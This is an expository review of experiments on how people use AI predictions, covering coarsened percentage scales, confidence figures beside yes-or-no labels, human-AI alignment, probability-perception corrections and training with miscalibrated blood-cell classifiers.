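To predict the effect of an untested message, the researchers assume that people's accuracy depends only on the probability the message conveys. Under this assumption, the wording doesn't affect accuracy, and neither does whether "75%" stands for statements that all scored 75% or for an even mix of statements that scored 60% and 90%. If the assumption holds, V shows how well people would do with any coarsened signal.

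The best signal then depends on whether V is *convex*, meaning that a straight line between any two points on the curve never runs below it. Suppose an AI scores half of the statements at 60% and the other half at 90%. The designer can show these scores or merge the two groups and show 75% for every statement. The next table gives invented accuracy figures for two people. One checks every statement carefully. The other does so only when the score is below 90%. At 90%, this person answers "true" without looking anything up and is right 90% of the time.

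| Percentage shown | Always checks | Stops checking at 90% |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 60% | 82% correct | 82% correct |
| 90% | 94% correct | 90% correct |
| Average with exact scores | 88% correct | 86% correct |
| 75% for every statement | 87% correct | 87% correct |

Merging the groups loses a point for the person who always checks, because their V is convex. The person who stops checking gains a point because they keep looking things up when they see "75%", so their V is not convex. V can also be non-convex if people under-respond most to extreme scores. But it is always convex for someone who updates rationally, puts in the same effort every time and has evidence independent of the AI's, so they can't gain from losing detail, as in Blackwell's result.

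A similar effect can arise when a person faces a fixed cost to start reviewing a case, as Yang (2025) models in *Algorithmic Advice, Human Review, and Shared Liability*. The best advice then depends on the beliefs at which the person starts or stops reviewing, and it can merge many different scores. Some evidence also suggests that people check less when an AI is more precise. In a field experiment by Fabrizio Dell'Acqua, cited by Agarwal and colleagues, recruiters put in nearly 40% less effort with more precise AI assessments and were more accurate with less precise ones.

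The fact-checkers' estimated curve was roughly convex, and a statistical test gave no evidence against convexity (p = 0.96). The researchers therefore predicted that no coarsened signal would beat the exact percentages when people made every decision.

They also predicted that using three levels would reduce accuracy only slightly. The curve falls, stays fairly flat through the middle, then rises, much like three straight lines joined together. Along a straight line, accuracy at the average score equals the average accuracy, so merging scores there doesn't reduce accuracy. The best three-level policy grouped scores as below 40%, 40% to 67%, and 68% or higher. Its predicted accuracy was 73.2%, compared with 73.5% for the full scale.

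Participants saw the average score of each group, which was 24%, 57% or 81%. More generally, *Coarse Information Design* (Lyu, Suen and Zhang, 2023) shows that when the value function is convex and the number of messages is limited, the best signal divides the scale into intervals, and each message corresponds to the average within its interval.

### Three levels did as well as the full scale

| Policy | Predicted accuracy | Actual accuracy |
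| --- | --- | --- |
| People decide and see the exact percentage | 73.5% | 72.3% |
| People decide and see one of three percentages | 73.2% | 72.5% |
| People decide without an AI assessment | 67.3% | 68.9% |
| AI decides confident cases; people decide the rest and see the exact percentage | 75.1% | 74.9% |
| AI decides confident cases; people decide the rest without its assessment | 74.8% | 74.7% |

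(The first prediction is simply the accuracy observed in the first stage.)

The 0.2-point difference between three levels and the full scale is well within what chance could produce (p = 0.724). Its standard error is about 0.5 points, which gives a 95% range from roughly 0.8 points worse with three levels to 1.2 points better. The researchers calculated that they had an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 1.4 points, so they could easily have missed a smaller one.

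The percentages people gave were also about equally good with either format. They missed the truth (0 for a false statement, 100 for a true one) by 33.8 points on average with the full scale and 33.9 with three levels. This comparison might show an effect that accuracy misses, since accuracy ignores how far an answer is from 50%. Participants used outside sources equally often with either format, and they took 44.6 seconds per statement with both. In the loan experiment, by contrast, the yes-or-no signal saved about three seconds per application.

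Each participant worked under all five policies, so habits from one could have carried over to the next. Among people working under their first policy, accuracy was 72.1% with the full scale and 74.3% with three levels. This comparison uses only a fifth of the data, and the standard error of the 2.2-point gap is about 1.2 points, so the gap could be due to chance. Still, three levels might help people who never see the full scale.

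In *A Sufficient Statistic for Designing and Evaluating Human-AI Collaboration*, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2024) registered the three-level policy after the first stage and before the second. They expected it to do about as well as the full scale, but added it as a harder test of their method because V had to predict accuracy under a more complicated signal. The prediction succeeded. For example, V implied accuracies of 73% at the low level and 79% at the high level, and participants reached 73% and 78%.

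Agarwal and colleagues call this the "stoplight" policy because a designer could label the levels red, yellow and green. Participants, however, saw the levels as "24%", "57%" or "81%", with no colours or verbal labels. These look like ordinary percentages, and with only eight statements per policy, some people may not have noticed that the values repeated. The researchers chose numbers so that wording would not affect the results. The experiment therefore tests whether a percentage scale needs many levels, but it can't show whether people find numbers harder to use than words.

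### Why people did worse than a confident AI

Participants were more accurate than the AI when its score was close to 50%, but less accurate when the score was below 33% or above 69%. In those two ranges, they would have been more accurate if they had always followed the AI, so they were giving its assessments too little weight.

They also made less effort when the AI was confident. People who saw a score of 100% spent about 40% less time on the statement than people who saw 50%. People were seven seconds faster with the percentage than with no AI assessment on statements scored above 75%, but only one second faster on those scored between 25% and 75%.

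This loss of effort did little harm overall. The researchers estimated how often participants would have been right using only their own information, and seeing the AI's percentage reduced this by only 0.1 points on average. The drop was 2.7 points for statements the AI scored below 25%. Effort therefore fell in the way that could have made V non-convex, but apparently not by enough.

The main reason people under-responded was overconfidence in what they had found out themselves. Of the statements that first-stage participants rated as certainly false, 29% were true, and of those they rated as certainly true, 16% were false. (Errors in the database's labels may account for some of this.)

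To separate overconfidence from distrust of the AI, the researchers first estimated what people knew on their own from the answers they gave without an AI assessment. They then estimated how people combined that knowledge with the AI's percentage. In their simplest model, a person raises the odds implied by each source to some power and multiplies the results. If the two sources are independent, a rational person uses a power of 1 for both. The fact-checkers used about 0.8 for the AI and 1.6 for their own information.

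Suppose half of all statements are true, and the AI gives a particular statement a 75% chance of being true, or odds of 3 to 1. The participant's own search suggests the statement is probably false, with odds of 1 to 2 that it is true.

- Combined correctly, the odds are 3 × 0.5 = 1.5, or a 60% chance that the statement is true.
- The participant's odds are 3^0.8 × 0.5^1.6, or about 0.79, which is a 44% chance. The answer is "false", which is probably wrong.
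- If the participant gave the AI its full weight but stayed overconfident, the chance would still be just under 50%.
- If the participant stopped being overconfident but kept underweighting the AI, it would be about 55%, and the answer would be "true".

The full analysis supports the same conclusion. Correcting overconfidence would raise accuracy by 1.7 of a possible 2.2 points, while correcting the underweighting of the AI would raise it by only 0.1. The researchers did not register this analysis in advance, and it assumes everyone combines the two sources by the same rule.

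Their earlier study of radiologists found the opposite. The radiologists weighted their own information about correctly (0.87) but gave the AI far too little weight (0.26). Agarwal and colleagues suggest that professionals may know their own abilities but distrust outside advice, while amateurs overrate themselves but are more open to it.

### Letting the AI decide when it is confident

People did worse than the AI when its confidence was high, so the researchers let it decide those cases alone. Under the best policy, the AI classified every statement with a score below 33% or above 69%, and people judged the rest with the exact percentage shown. This raised accuracy from 72.3% to 74.9%. It also beat the 73.3% the AI would have achieved alone, because people added useful information when the AI's confidence was low.

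The change also reduced people's work. They had to judge fewer than half of the statements, and their average time per statement fell from about 45 seconds to 20, counting those the AI decided as zero seconds.

Seeing the percentage hardly changed people's accuracy on the statements they still judged. Accuracy was 74.7% without it, a difference of 0.2 points that could easily be chance (p = 0.44). A score between 33% and 69% adds little to what someone can learn from a search. Most of the benefit of a percentage scale in this experiment came from confident scores, for which human judgment was not needed.

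When a person has to make every decision, a designer might exaggerate the AI's scores to counter people's under-response to them. The researchers calculated the effect of displaying 100% for every score of at least 75% and 0% for every score of 32% or less. Accuracy would be 74.7% if people treated these figures like unaltered percentages. Once people learned what the figures meant, accuracy would drop to 73.3%, slightly below the 73.5% predicted for unaltered percentages, because the exaggerated scale hides detail.

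The case for leaving confident predictions to the AI gets stronger as models improve. Agarwal and colleagues estimated the effect of replacing GPT-4o with GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model in mid-2026. With web access, the new model classified 86.4% of a sample of statements correctly on its own. If people made every decision after seeing its percentages, they would be expected to get 83.0% right. The best policy for dividing statements between the AI and people would leave about 14% to people and reach 86.7% accuracy. These forecasts assume that people would respond to a given percentage from the new model as they did to the same percentage from GPT-4o.

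### Why the loan specialists' result was different

The two experiments conflict less than they appear to from their headline figures. Using coarser predictions raised accuracy by 3.8 points more in the loan experiment than in the fact-checking one, but the 95% range for that difference is roughly 0.3 to 7.3 points. After adjusting the loan figures for the difficulty of the applications, the difference is 2.7 points and the range just includes zero. The loan experiment's margins of error are probably also too narrow.

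The fact-checkers also had much less to gain. Loan specialists who saw the percentage were 12 points below their rational benchmark, and the yes-or-no signal closed a third of that gap. For the fact-checkers, the researchers built a statistical classifier that combined each person's answer with the AI's percentage as well as possible. It was right 75.3% of the time, about two points more than the fact-checkers. A fully rational person might do better, so 75.3% is a minimum for the rational benchmark. Closing a third of a two-point gap would raise accuracy by about 0.7 points, half the smallest effect the experiment could reliably detect.

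Even so, the main reason to expect a real difference between the two tasks is what people knew. The loan model had used every fact the specialists saw, so overriding it made a decision less likely to be right. The fact-checkers could use the internet, and their unaided judgments were only weakly correlated with the AI's assessments (0.20 for false statements and 0.13 for true ones).

This matters most at mid-range scores, where the yes-or-no signal had helped loan specialists by making them follow the model more often. For a statement scored at 57%, following the AI gives 57% accuracy, while fact-checkers who saw that score reached 64%. A signal that led them to follow the AI on such statements would have made them less accurate.

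Agarwal and colleagues provide some direct support for this explanation. They reanalysed their first-stage data as if the goal were *adherence*, meaning that people give the answer the AI favours. The curve for adherence is not convex, and the best signal for that goal has two levels, with the cut-off between 52% and 53%. This signal is almost the same as the one that worked best for the loan specialists. In the loan task, more adherence meant more accuracy, but this did not hold in fact-checking. The reanalysis is only a calculation, because the researchers never showed participants a two-level signal.

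*A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) models people who treat an AI's recommendation as independent of their own information even though both rest partly on the same evidence. In the model, the degree of overlap helps determine whether AI assistance improves or impairs their decisions. Loan specialists who read an application and then saw a score based on the same application were at high risk of this mistake.

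Overlap also undermines the assumption behind V, as Dreyfuss and Hoong point out. A person who knows exactly what the AI knows can only guess if "50%" means that the statement scored exactly 50%, but already knows every answer if "50%" covers a mix of statements scored at 0% and 100%. The two messages convey the same probability but lead to very different accuracy, so V can't predict how a merged message will affect accuracy. Dreyfuss and Hoong's own theorem does not need the assumption behind V.

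The fact-checking data slightly violated the assumption behind V. People without an AI assessment did 1.6 points better than predicted, probably because statements that were easy for the AI were also easier for them. The violation may have been much larger in the loan experiment. If V had been convex there and the assumption had held, the yes-or-no signal could only have beaten the percentage by chance.

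The number of levels is another plausible explanation. The yes-or-no signal helped loan specialists by merging doubtful approvals with strong ones. The three-level policy kept doubtful statements in a separate group, labelled "57%". It merged scores only where people would mostly have given the same answer anyway, so it was unlikely to produce the effect seen with loans. With V convex, the researchers' method predicts that two levels would do no better than the full scale in fact-checking, but nobody has tested this.

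Wording could also have contributed. The loan specialists' "yes" sounded like advice and left them to guess how far above 50 the score was. Someone who guesses too high will follow the message more often, which helps if the model is more accurate than they are. A fact-checker who saw "81%" was given the group's average and no suggested answer.

The participants' occupations may also matter, if professionals distrust AI more than amateurs do. Pooling should help most when people give a model's score too little weight compared with their own view. But both groups did this, whether from distrust or overconfidence, so it is unclear why the difference between professionals and amateurs would reverse the result.

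The response scales differed as well. Loan specialists gave a percentage and then chose to approve or deny. Fact-checkers only moved a slider, and the researchers derived the answer from its position. A yes-or-no message may influence people more when they have to give a yes-or-no answer.

Neither experiment varied any of these features separately. Showing fact-checkers a yes-or-no message with a 50% cutoff would test whether two levels help people who have useful knowledge of their own. Replacing each "yes" or "no" shown to loan specialists with the average score for that answer would test whether their improvement depended on the wording.

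## Experiments that add a confidence figure to a yes-or-no prediction

Many AI systems show a predicted answer with a confidence figure, as in "will repay, 63% confident". To find out whether the figure helps, researchers can show some people only the answer (the *label*) and others the label with the figure. Marusich, Bakdash and colleagues (2023), in *Using AI Uncertainty Quantification to Improve Human Decision-Making*, did this with 445 members of the public and found that the figure improved decisions slightly. Related experiments suggest that the benefit may be small because people shift their answers towards the AI's when it expresses more confidence, but often not far enough, and because their own confidence can mislead them. None of these experiments tests whether a percentage could replace the label.

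### Labels with and without an uncertainty figure

Each participant read descriptions of real people from one of three public datasets and chose between two possible outcomes for each person. In the census task, participants judged whether a person had a high income; in the credit task, whether a borrower was a good or bad risk; and in the student task, whether a student would pass a class. Random guessing would have been right half the time.

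The AI, a random forest, was right on 88% of the selected cases in the census task, 82% in the student task and 76% in the credit task. Participants were in three groups of about 150 people: one saw no AI output, one saw the label, and one saw the label with a picture of the AI's estimated probability. Each person judged 40 cases, rated their confidence in every answer from 1 to 5, and then learned whether they had been right.

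The label raised accuracy a great deal, and the uncertainty figure raised it a little more. Judging from the tests Marusich and colleagues report, the figure added about a quarter as much accuracy as the label had. The margin of error runs from roughly 4% to 44% of the label's benefit, so the figure's contribution could be trivial or substantial. This added gain is barely statistically significant (p = 0.049 after correcting for multiple comparisons), but the researchers had predicted it.

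People who saw the figure also judged their own reliability better, in that their confident answers were more often the correct ones. They spent about as long on each case as people who did not see it.

As in the loan experiment, a perfectly rational participant would have followed the label every time and gained nothing from the confidence figure. The figure can only have helped by making people go against the label less often, or in cases where doing so did less harm. Almost everyone still went against it too often. Only 2 of the 150 people who saw the label alone were more accurate than the AI, compared with 7 of the 148 who also saw the figure, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

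The uncertainty estimates were unusually good. Marusich and colleagues ran the model on 100 slightly altered copies of each case and estimated uncertainty from the resulting probabilities. They then checked the estimates against the correct answers before showing them to anyone, which a bank or school could not do for new cases. They accept that poorer estimates might not help.

According to the literature review in *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?*, Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020) found that confidence scores helped people trust an AI to the right degree but did not by themselves improve the decisions people and the AI made together. Barbosa and colleagues (2022) found that showing people class probabilities for ambiguous pictures of animals brought no significant improvement and made some of them more sceptical.

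### A single probability or a range

In a second experiment, Marusich and colleagues gave all 600 participants a label with some form of uncertainty information. Half saw a single probability, and half saw a range of probabilities, which also shows how stable the estimate is. Within each half, some saw a needle on a dial and others saw a dot plot. The dots could show which values in a range were most common, while the needle display showed only how wide the range was.

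The researchers expected the range to help, especially when shown as a dot plot. Neither the range nor the type of picture measurably affected accuracy (p = 0.60 and 0.69, respectively) or how well people's confidence matched their accuracy. Because nobody saw a label alone, the experiment can't confirm that uncertainty figures help, but it does suggest that people couldn't use more detail than a single probability in these tasks.

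### When the AI's confidence and a person's own confidence conflict

A person who sees a confidence figure has to combine it with their own view. *Human-Aligned Calibration for AI-Assisted Decision Making* proved that this can lead to poor decisions even when the figure is perfectly calibrated. The missing condition is called *alignment*. The AI and the person are aligned if, whenever both are at least as confident in case B as in case A, the outcome is also at least as likely in B as in A.

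In *Human-Alignment Influences the Utility of AI-assisted Decision Making*, Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez (2025) used a card game to study alignment. A computer picks a card at random from a pile of 65 red and black cards. The player sees 21 cards from the pile and has to guess the colour of the picked card.

Suppose two piles of cards are equally common, one with 64% red cards and one with 44%, and the AI displays a 54% chance of red for both. The figure is calibrated because the card is red 54% of the time overall.

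- In an aligned game, the player sees mostly red cards from the 64% pile and mostly black cards from the 44% pile. A player who bets on whichever colour they have seen more of is right 64% of the time with the first pile and 56% with the second, or 60% on average.
- In a misaligned game, the player sees mostly black cards from the 64% pile and mostly red cards from the 44% pile. The more confident they are in red, the less likely red is. They could still be right 60% of the time, but only by betting against their own impression. The best sensible policy is to ignore what they have seen and always bet on red, which is right 54% of the time.

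The experiment had 703 participants, 302 of whom supplied data only for a later correction. In each of 24 rounds, participants stated their confidence that the card was red and made a first guess. They then saw the AI's percentage, without a separate label, and could change their guess. They won or lost one point per round, worth 12 pence.

The researchers varied alignment by choosing which cards to show. The AI's percentages were calibrated and identical in the first three groups below. The alignment error is the largest drop in the actual chance of red from one situation to another in which the player and the AI were both at least as confident.

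| Cards shown to the player | Largest alignment error |
| --- | --- |
| Fair sample of the pile | 6 points |
| Sample that exaggerates how the pile differs from the AI's figure | 10 points |
| Sample that tends to reverse that difference | 20 points |
| Reversed sample, with corrected AI percentages | 12 points |

Alignment mattered most when players first chose the wrong colour, the one less common in the pile. Players in the two better-aligned groups then switched to the more common colour at least 15 percentage points more often than players in the group with reversed samples.

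The theory explains little of this large difference. Unlike in the example above, the best accuracy a sensible rule could achieve in the actual game was nearly the same in every group, but players with reversed samples fell further short of it. Their wrong first guesses also came from different piles and more misleading cards than the other groups' wrong guesses did, so some of the 15 points may reflect mistakes that were harder to correct.

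The last row of the table reports a more practical test, because a designer can change the AI's percentages but usually not what people see for themselves. The researchers sorted rounds from the extra participants into 20 groups by the player's confidence and the AI's percentage, then calculated the actual share of red cards in each group. New players saw that share in place of the AI's original figure. This raised the rate of good final guesses by only 2 points. The evidence for an improvement was strong when the first guess had been right and weak when it had been wrong. The method also requires people to state their confidence before they see the AI's figure, and it gives two people different percentages for the same case if their confidence differs.

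Misalignment can also make a detailed scale harder to learn from experience. In *Learning to Decide with AI Assistance under Human-Alignment*, Corvelo Benz, Straitouri and Gomez-Rodriguez (2026) measure a learner's total loss relative to someone who already makes the best possible use of the AI's signal. They prove that in the worst case this loss grows with the square root of the number of combinations of human and AI confidence. For a person with four levels of confidence, a scale of 101 percentages gives 404 combinations and a yes-or-no prediction gives 8, so the bound is about seven times as high for percentages. With perfect alignment, the number of AI levels no longer matters, because the person has to learn only one cut-off for each level of their own confidence. The general bound is pessimistic for real people because it allows for a learner who doesn't assume that 90% means a higher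 chance than 60%.

The similar term "confidence alignment" has another meaning in *As Confidence Aligns* (2025), where it refers to people's self-confidence moving towards the AI's.

### Correcting for distorted perception of probabilities

People may also misperceive the percentage itself, like the hypothetical loan manager who treated 80% as 67%. In prospect theory, an account of risky choice by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, people treat small probabilities as larger than they are and large ones as smaller. A standard formula for the perceived value of a probability p is

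w(p) = p^γ / (p^γ + (1 − p)^γ)^(1/γ),

where γ is a number that measures the distortion. If γ is 1, people perceive probabilities correctly, and lower values mean more distortion. *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?* uses 0.71, an estimate for Americans from an international survey, and tests whether adjusting the displayed figures can cancel the distortion.

The formula has no simple inverse, so the researchers used an approximation. The table shows what the two formulas give.

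| Actual chance | Perceived chance if displayed unchanged | Figure displayed after correction |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 17% | 5% |
| 50% | 46% | 56% |
| 80% | 68% | 94% |
| 90% | 79% | almost 100% |

At the top of the scale the approximation overshoots. An exact inverse would display 80% as about 91%, and 90% as about 97%.

The researchers ran two tasks with online workers, who each judged 20 cases. In the first task, 150 people saw a predicted chance of rain and rated how likely they were to cancel an outdoor activity. In the second, 175 people rated how likely they were to approve a loan, both before and after seeing the predicted chance of repayment. Each person saw one of five kinds of percentage: the neural network's raw output, a calibrated version, either of these with the correction for perception, or corrected percentages paired with random outcomes.

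Calibration alone had almost no effect. People's ratings followed the calibrated percentages about as closely as the raw ones, and people trusted both equally. This is less surprising given that the raw percentages were off by only about 9 points on average for rain and 6 for loans, errors too small for anyone to notice reliably in 20 cases.

In both tasks, people's ratings correlated more strongly with the predictions when the display combined calibration with the perception correction than when it used calibration alone. The combination also did better than every other display, though in the loan task its advantage over raw percentages with the same correction was not statistically significant. People reported less trust when the outcomes were random, but their trust did not otherwise differ significantly between displays. The 2026 conference version of *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?*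 concludes that the correction is crucial and calibration alone is not enough.

A stronger correlation doesn't necessarily mean better decisions. Someone who cancels a picnic if the chance of rain is above 30%, and otherwise goes ahead, is acting sensibly. But their ratings will correlate less with the forecast than those of someone who becomes steadily more inclined to cancel as the percentage rises. For the loan task, where answers could be right or wrong, the paper reports an average bonus of 31 cents across all participants but does not compare earnings between displays.

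Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou reported in 2022 that people made more accurate final decisions when an AI's confidence was exaggerated. In Stanford HAI's *Worse AI Counterintuitively Enhances Human Decision Making and Performance*, Zou suggests that people are used to advisers who have to be quite sure before anyone takes them seriously. But the benefit may not last. Agarwal and colleagues calculated that exaggerated scores would help fact-checkers only until they learned what the scores meant, and 20 cases give people little chance to learn that.

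### Reactions to a confident accusation

Under-response can also depend on what the AI predicts. Loconte, Monaro and colleagues (2025), in *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments*, asked people to judge whether short personal stories about car accidents, surgery or missed deadlines were true or contained lies. Their analysis covers 373 people, who each judged ten stories. An invented AI gave its verdict on a slider from certain lie to certain truth, and participants answered on an identical slider. Some participants learned that the AI was 89% accurate and the others that it was 54% accurate, and these figures roughly matched how often its verdicts were right.

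The researchers report that people's answers differed more from the AI's when the AI was more confident, especially when it called a story a lie. Adding the reported differences to the AI's approximate scores gives people's average answers, here on a scale from 0 (certain lie) to 100 (certain truth).

| AI's score | Average answer with the 89% AI | Average answer with the 54% AI |
| --- | --- | --- |
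| 5 | 31 | 45 |
| 15 | 41 | 43 |
| 25 | 40 | 47 |
| 35 | 47 | 51 |
| 45 | 53 | 51 |
| 55 | 63 | 61 |
| 65 | 69 | 65 |
| 75 | 71 | 64 |
| 85 | 76 | 72 |
| 95 | 80 | 72 |

People did respond to the AI's confidence, but too little. When the 89%-accurate AI's score rose by 90 points, from near-certain lie to near-certain truth, the average answer rose by 49. With the 54%-accurate AI it rose by 27, so people sensibly gave the weaker model less weight. Under-response makes the gap between the person and the AI grow as the AI becomes more confident. Someone who always moves halfway from 50 towards the AI's score will be 5 points away from a score of 60 and 20 points away from a score of 90, without becoming any more suspicious of the AI.

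People also leaned towards believing the stories. When the AI was almost undecided, the average answer was above 50 whichever verdict it favoured. A steady bias of about 6 to 8 points towards truth, combined with under-response, accounts for most of the difference between accusations and other verdicts. One result suggests that something else also contributed. With the 54% AI, average answers barely changed as its accusations became more confident, from a score of 25 down to 5.

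Loconte and colleagues suggest that the resistance arises because people assume honesty by default and are reluctant to call someone a liar, and because they overrate their own ability to spot lies. Those who thought they were better than the AI at spotting lies tended to depart from its predictions more. They were wrong, at least in the 89% group. Given a random pair of one true and one false story, the 89% AI had a 90% chance of scoring the true one higher, while the people it assisted had a 76% chance. In the 54% group, the chances were 57% for people and 54% for the AI, which is not a significant difference.

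The experiment is a weak test of confidence figures in particular, because the researchers assigned the AI's confidence at random. The 89% AI was as likely to be right when its confidence was low as when it was high. Participants would therefore have been correct to lower a score of 95 to 89, but they lowered it further. They also earned nothing for accuracy, so they had less reason to follow a verdict they disliked.

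In another experiment, people relied heavily on the AI's stated confidence, which was sometimes informative. Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues (2026), in *Too Sure for Our Own Good*, had 184 people solve 20 logic puzzles, first alone and then with advice from an AI that said it was highly, moderately or slightly confident. The advice was right half the time. Accuracy rose by 20 points on puzzles where the AI was highly confident and right or slightly confident and wrong, but by 2 points where it was highly confident and wrong or slightly confident and right. When people's first answer was wrong and the advice was right, they mostly accepted the advice if the AI was highly confident and mostly rejected it otherwise.

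Fregosi and colleagues call the helpful cases "calibrated", a stricter use of the word than usual. A calibrated AI that is 90% confident is still wrong one time in ten, so people who trust it will sometimes be misled. A real system that gave the same advice with calibrated confidence would therefore probably produce less than the 20-point gain.

### Why a number beside a label is different from a number alone

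The experiments used different combinations of formats, and none included all three.

| Experiment | Label alone | Percentage alone | Label with confidence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Loan specialists (Dreyfuss and Hoong) | yes | yes | no |
| Census, credit and student tasks (Marusich and colleagues) | yes | no | yes |
| Card game (Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez) | no | yes | no |
| Rain and loan tasks (*Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?*) | no | yes | no |
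| Lie detection (Loconte and colleagues) | no | no | yes |
| Logic puzzles (Fregosi and colleagues) | no | no | yes, in words |

People who see a yes-or-no prediction with a confidence figure can follow the prediction and use the figure only to decide when to doubt it. If they see only a percentage, they must first work out which action it supports. So even if adding a figure to a prediction helps, people might do worse if the prediction were removed.

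The label can also mislead where a risk percentage would not. If a doctor should refer any patient whose risk of cancer is above 6%, "benign, 85% confident" looks like a reason not to refer, even though it means a 15% risk. None of the experiments in the table would reveal this problem, because none treated one kind of error as worse than the other.

The results from the loan specialists and from Marusich and colleagues are hard to reconcile. In both experiments, the AI had all the information that people had, and the label used the right cut-off. Dreyfuss and Hoong think their yes-or-no signal succeeded because it hid the exact score, so people gave modest scores more weight. If that is correct, adding the exact probability to a label should make decisions worse, yet Marusich and colleagues found a small improvement. Their participants were members of the public, who may have had weaker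 opinions to weigh against a modest score. One of the two results may also be a fluke, since neither is far from the margin of error. An experiment could settle this by giving the same people labels, percentages and both together for the same cases.

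## Learners shown probabilities or labels for images of blood cells

The format of an AI's predictions can also affect what people learn from it, which matters if they later have to judge cases without it. In *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration*, 300 novices estimated the chance that a white blood cell was a *blast*, an immature cell that in abnormal numbers is a sign of cancer. They practised with an AI that was right about 94% of the time, then took a test without it. Those who had practised with overly cautious percentages became better calibrated. Calibration did not improve among those who had seen well-calibrated percentages, most of them close to 0 or 100%, or among those who had seen only the labels "Blast" and "Non-Blast".

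### One model, three displays

The participants were Americans recruited online, in three groups of 100. After looking at 40 labelled examples, they judged cells in three phases, typing a percentage from 0 to 100 each time.

1. In training, they judged 100 cells and saw the true type after each answer.
2. In practice, they judged 100 more and saw the AI's prediction after each answer instead of the true type.
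3. In the test, they judged 180 cells with no AI and no feedback. Better answers here raised their chance of winning $4.

Half of the cells in each phase were blasts, and participants knew this. Three specialists at Vanderbilt University Medical Center had agreed on the type of every cell. The researchers compared the training answers with the answers to 120 of the test cells, leaving out the repeats.

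The AI was a neural network that had learned from the averaged percentages of skilled annotators, not from yes-or-no answers. It therefore expressed a human level of certainty, which was too little for a model that is right 94% of the time. Each group saw its output in a different form:

- *Cautious percentages* were the network's original scores, such as "86% probability of being a Blast".
- *Recalibrated percentages* were the same scores after a correction that matched them to the network's accuracy. More than 80% of them were at or below 10%, or at or above 90%.
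- *Labels* gave only the more likely type, with a cut-off at 50%.

The correction multiplies the log odds of each score by a constant. With a constant of 2, for example, 70% becomes 84% and 86% becomes 97%, while 50% stays the same. All three displays therefore favoured the same answer for every cell.

The two percentage displays also contained the same information, apart from rounding, because each cautious score corresponds to exactly one recalibrated score. Any difference in learning between these two groups must therefore come from how people used the percentages.

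### The Brier score and its parts

The researchers scored answers with the *Brier score*, the average squared difference between the stated probability of a blast and the outcome, which is 1 for a blast and 0 for a non-blast. Lower scores are better. For an answer of 90%, the squared difference is 0.01 if the cell is a blast and 0.81 if it is not. Someone who answers 50% every time scores 0.25.

In 1973 the meteorologist Allan Murphy showed how to split the score into three parts:

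Brier score = reliability − resolution + uncertainty.

*Reliability*, despite its name, measures calibration error. To calculate it, researchers group answers by the percentage given, square the difference between that percentage and the actual rate of blasts in each group, and average the results. Perfect calibration gives 0. *Resolution* measures discrimination, or how well the answers separate blasts from other cells. It is the average squared difference between each group's actual rate and the overall rate, so higher values are better. *Uncertainty* depends only on the overall rate and was fixed here at 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25.

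Suppose a learner gives half of the cells a 90% chance of being blasts and the other half a 10% chance. Blasts make up 70% of the first group and 30% of the second.

- Her reliability is (0.9 − 0.7)² = 0.04, and the 10% answers give the same figure.
- Her resolution is (0.7 − 0.5)² = 0.04.
- Her Brier score is 0.04 − 0.04 + 0.25 = 0.25.

She can tell the cells apart to some extent, but she scores no better than someone who always answers 50%. If she had answered 70% and 30% instead, her calibration error would have been zero and her score 0.21, without her knowing any more about blood cells. *Variance estimation for Brier Score decomposition* (2013) gives the rule that a forecast is useful only if its resolution is larger than its reliability.

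This learner is *over-extreme*, meaning her answers are closer to 0% or 100% than her ability to tell the cells apart justifies. Most novices in the experiment were also over-extreme.

### Only the cautious percentages improved calibration

The table shows average results in training and in the final test.

| Display during practice | Calibration error (reliability) | Discrimination (resolution) | Correct classifications |
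| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cautious percentages | 0.063 → 0.041 | 0.058 → 0.068 | 70.3% → 73.9% |
| Recalibrated percentages | 0.062 → 0.068 | 0.059 → 0.061 | 69.2% → 72.2% |
| Labels | 0.067 → 0.067 | 0.047 → 0.052 | 67.3% → 69.9% |

The researchers estimate that calibration error fell by 0.020 in the group with cautious percentages, with a 95% range of 0.011 to 0.030. They estimated changes separately, so these figures differ slightly from the differences between the averages. The improvement was clearly larger than in either of the other groups, which did not differ detectably from each other.

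A related measure, the average gap between people's percentages and the actual rates, fell from about 21 percentage points to 16 with the cautious display and stayed at 21 or 22 with the others.

Classification accuracy, which counts any answer above 50% as "blast", rose by about 3 to 4 points in every group. There was no evidence that the display affected this gain. Practice alone may explain it, since all the groups had the same amount.

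Putting the averages into Murphy's formula gives approximate Brier scores on the test of 0.223 for learners who had seen cautious percentages, 0.257 for those who had seen recalibrated ones and 0.265 for those who had seen labels. Lower scores are better, and answering 50% for every cell would have scored 0.25. The recalibrated and label groups did slightly worse than that on average, although they classified about 70% of the cells correctly. The chance of winning the $4 was 1 minus the Brier score, or about 74% for these two groups, 78% for the cautious group and 75% for someone who always answered 50%.

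To find out what had changed, the researchers fitted a curve that relates people's answers to the actual rates:

log odds of a blast = α × log odds of the answer + β.

If α is 1 and β is 0, answers match the actual rates. An α below 1 means answers are too extreme, and β measures a general lean towards one type of cell. All three groups started with α just under 0.3. After practice, α rose to 0.55 with cautious percentages but stayed at 0.28 with recalibrated percentages and reached only 0.33 with labels.

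On the average curves, when people in the cautious group answered 90%, the cell was a blast about 68% of the time in training and 76% of the time in the test. In the recalibrated group, these figures were about 66% and 65%. In training, almost half of the answers in every group were extreme (10% or lower, or 90% or higher). By the test, this share had fallen below 40% in the cautious group and hardly changed in the others.

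This kind of improvement does not show up in classification accuracy, but it matters when the threshold for acting is not 50%. Suppose a doctor should order another test whenever the chance of a blast exceeds 30%. A person who answers 10% would not order it. Judging from the curve for the cautious group, cells given that answer in training were blasts about 37% of the time, so that decision would have been a mistake. In the final test the rate was about 23%, so the same decision would have been correct.

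### Why the well-calibrated percentages taught so little

An accurate model can be well calibrated only if most of its percentages are close to 0% or 100%. If a calibrated model gives a cell an 80% chance of being a blast, the answer "blast" has an 80% chance of being right. The model's average confidence in the answer it rates more likely must therefore equal its accuracy. A calibrated model that is right 94% of the time must have an average confidence of 94%. It could give a 50% chance of being a blast to at most 12% of the cells, and only if it gave exactly 0% or 100% to all the others.

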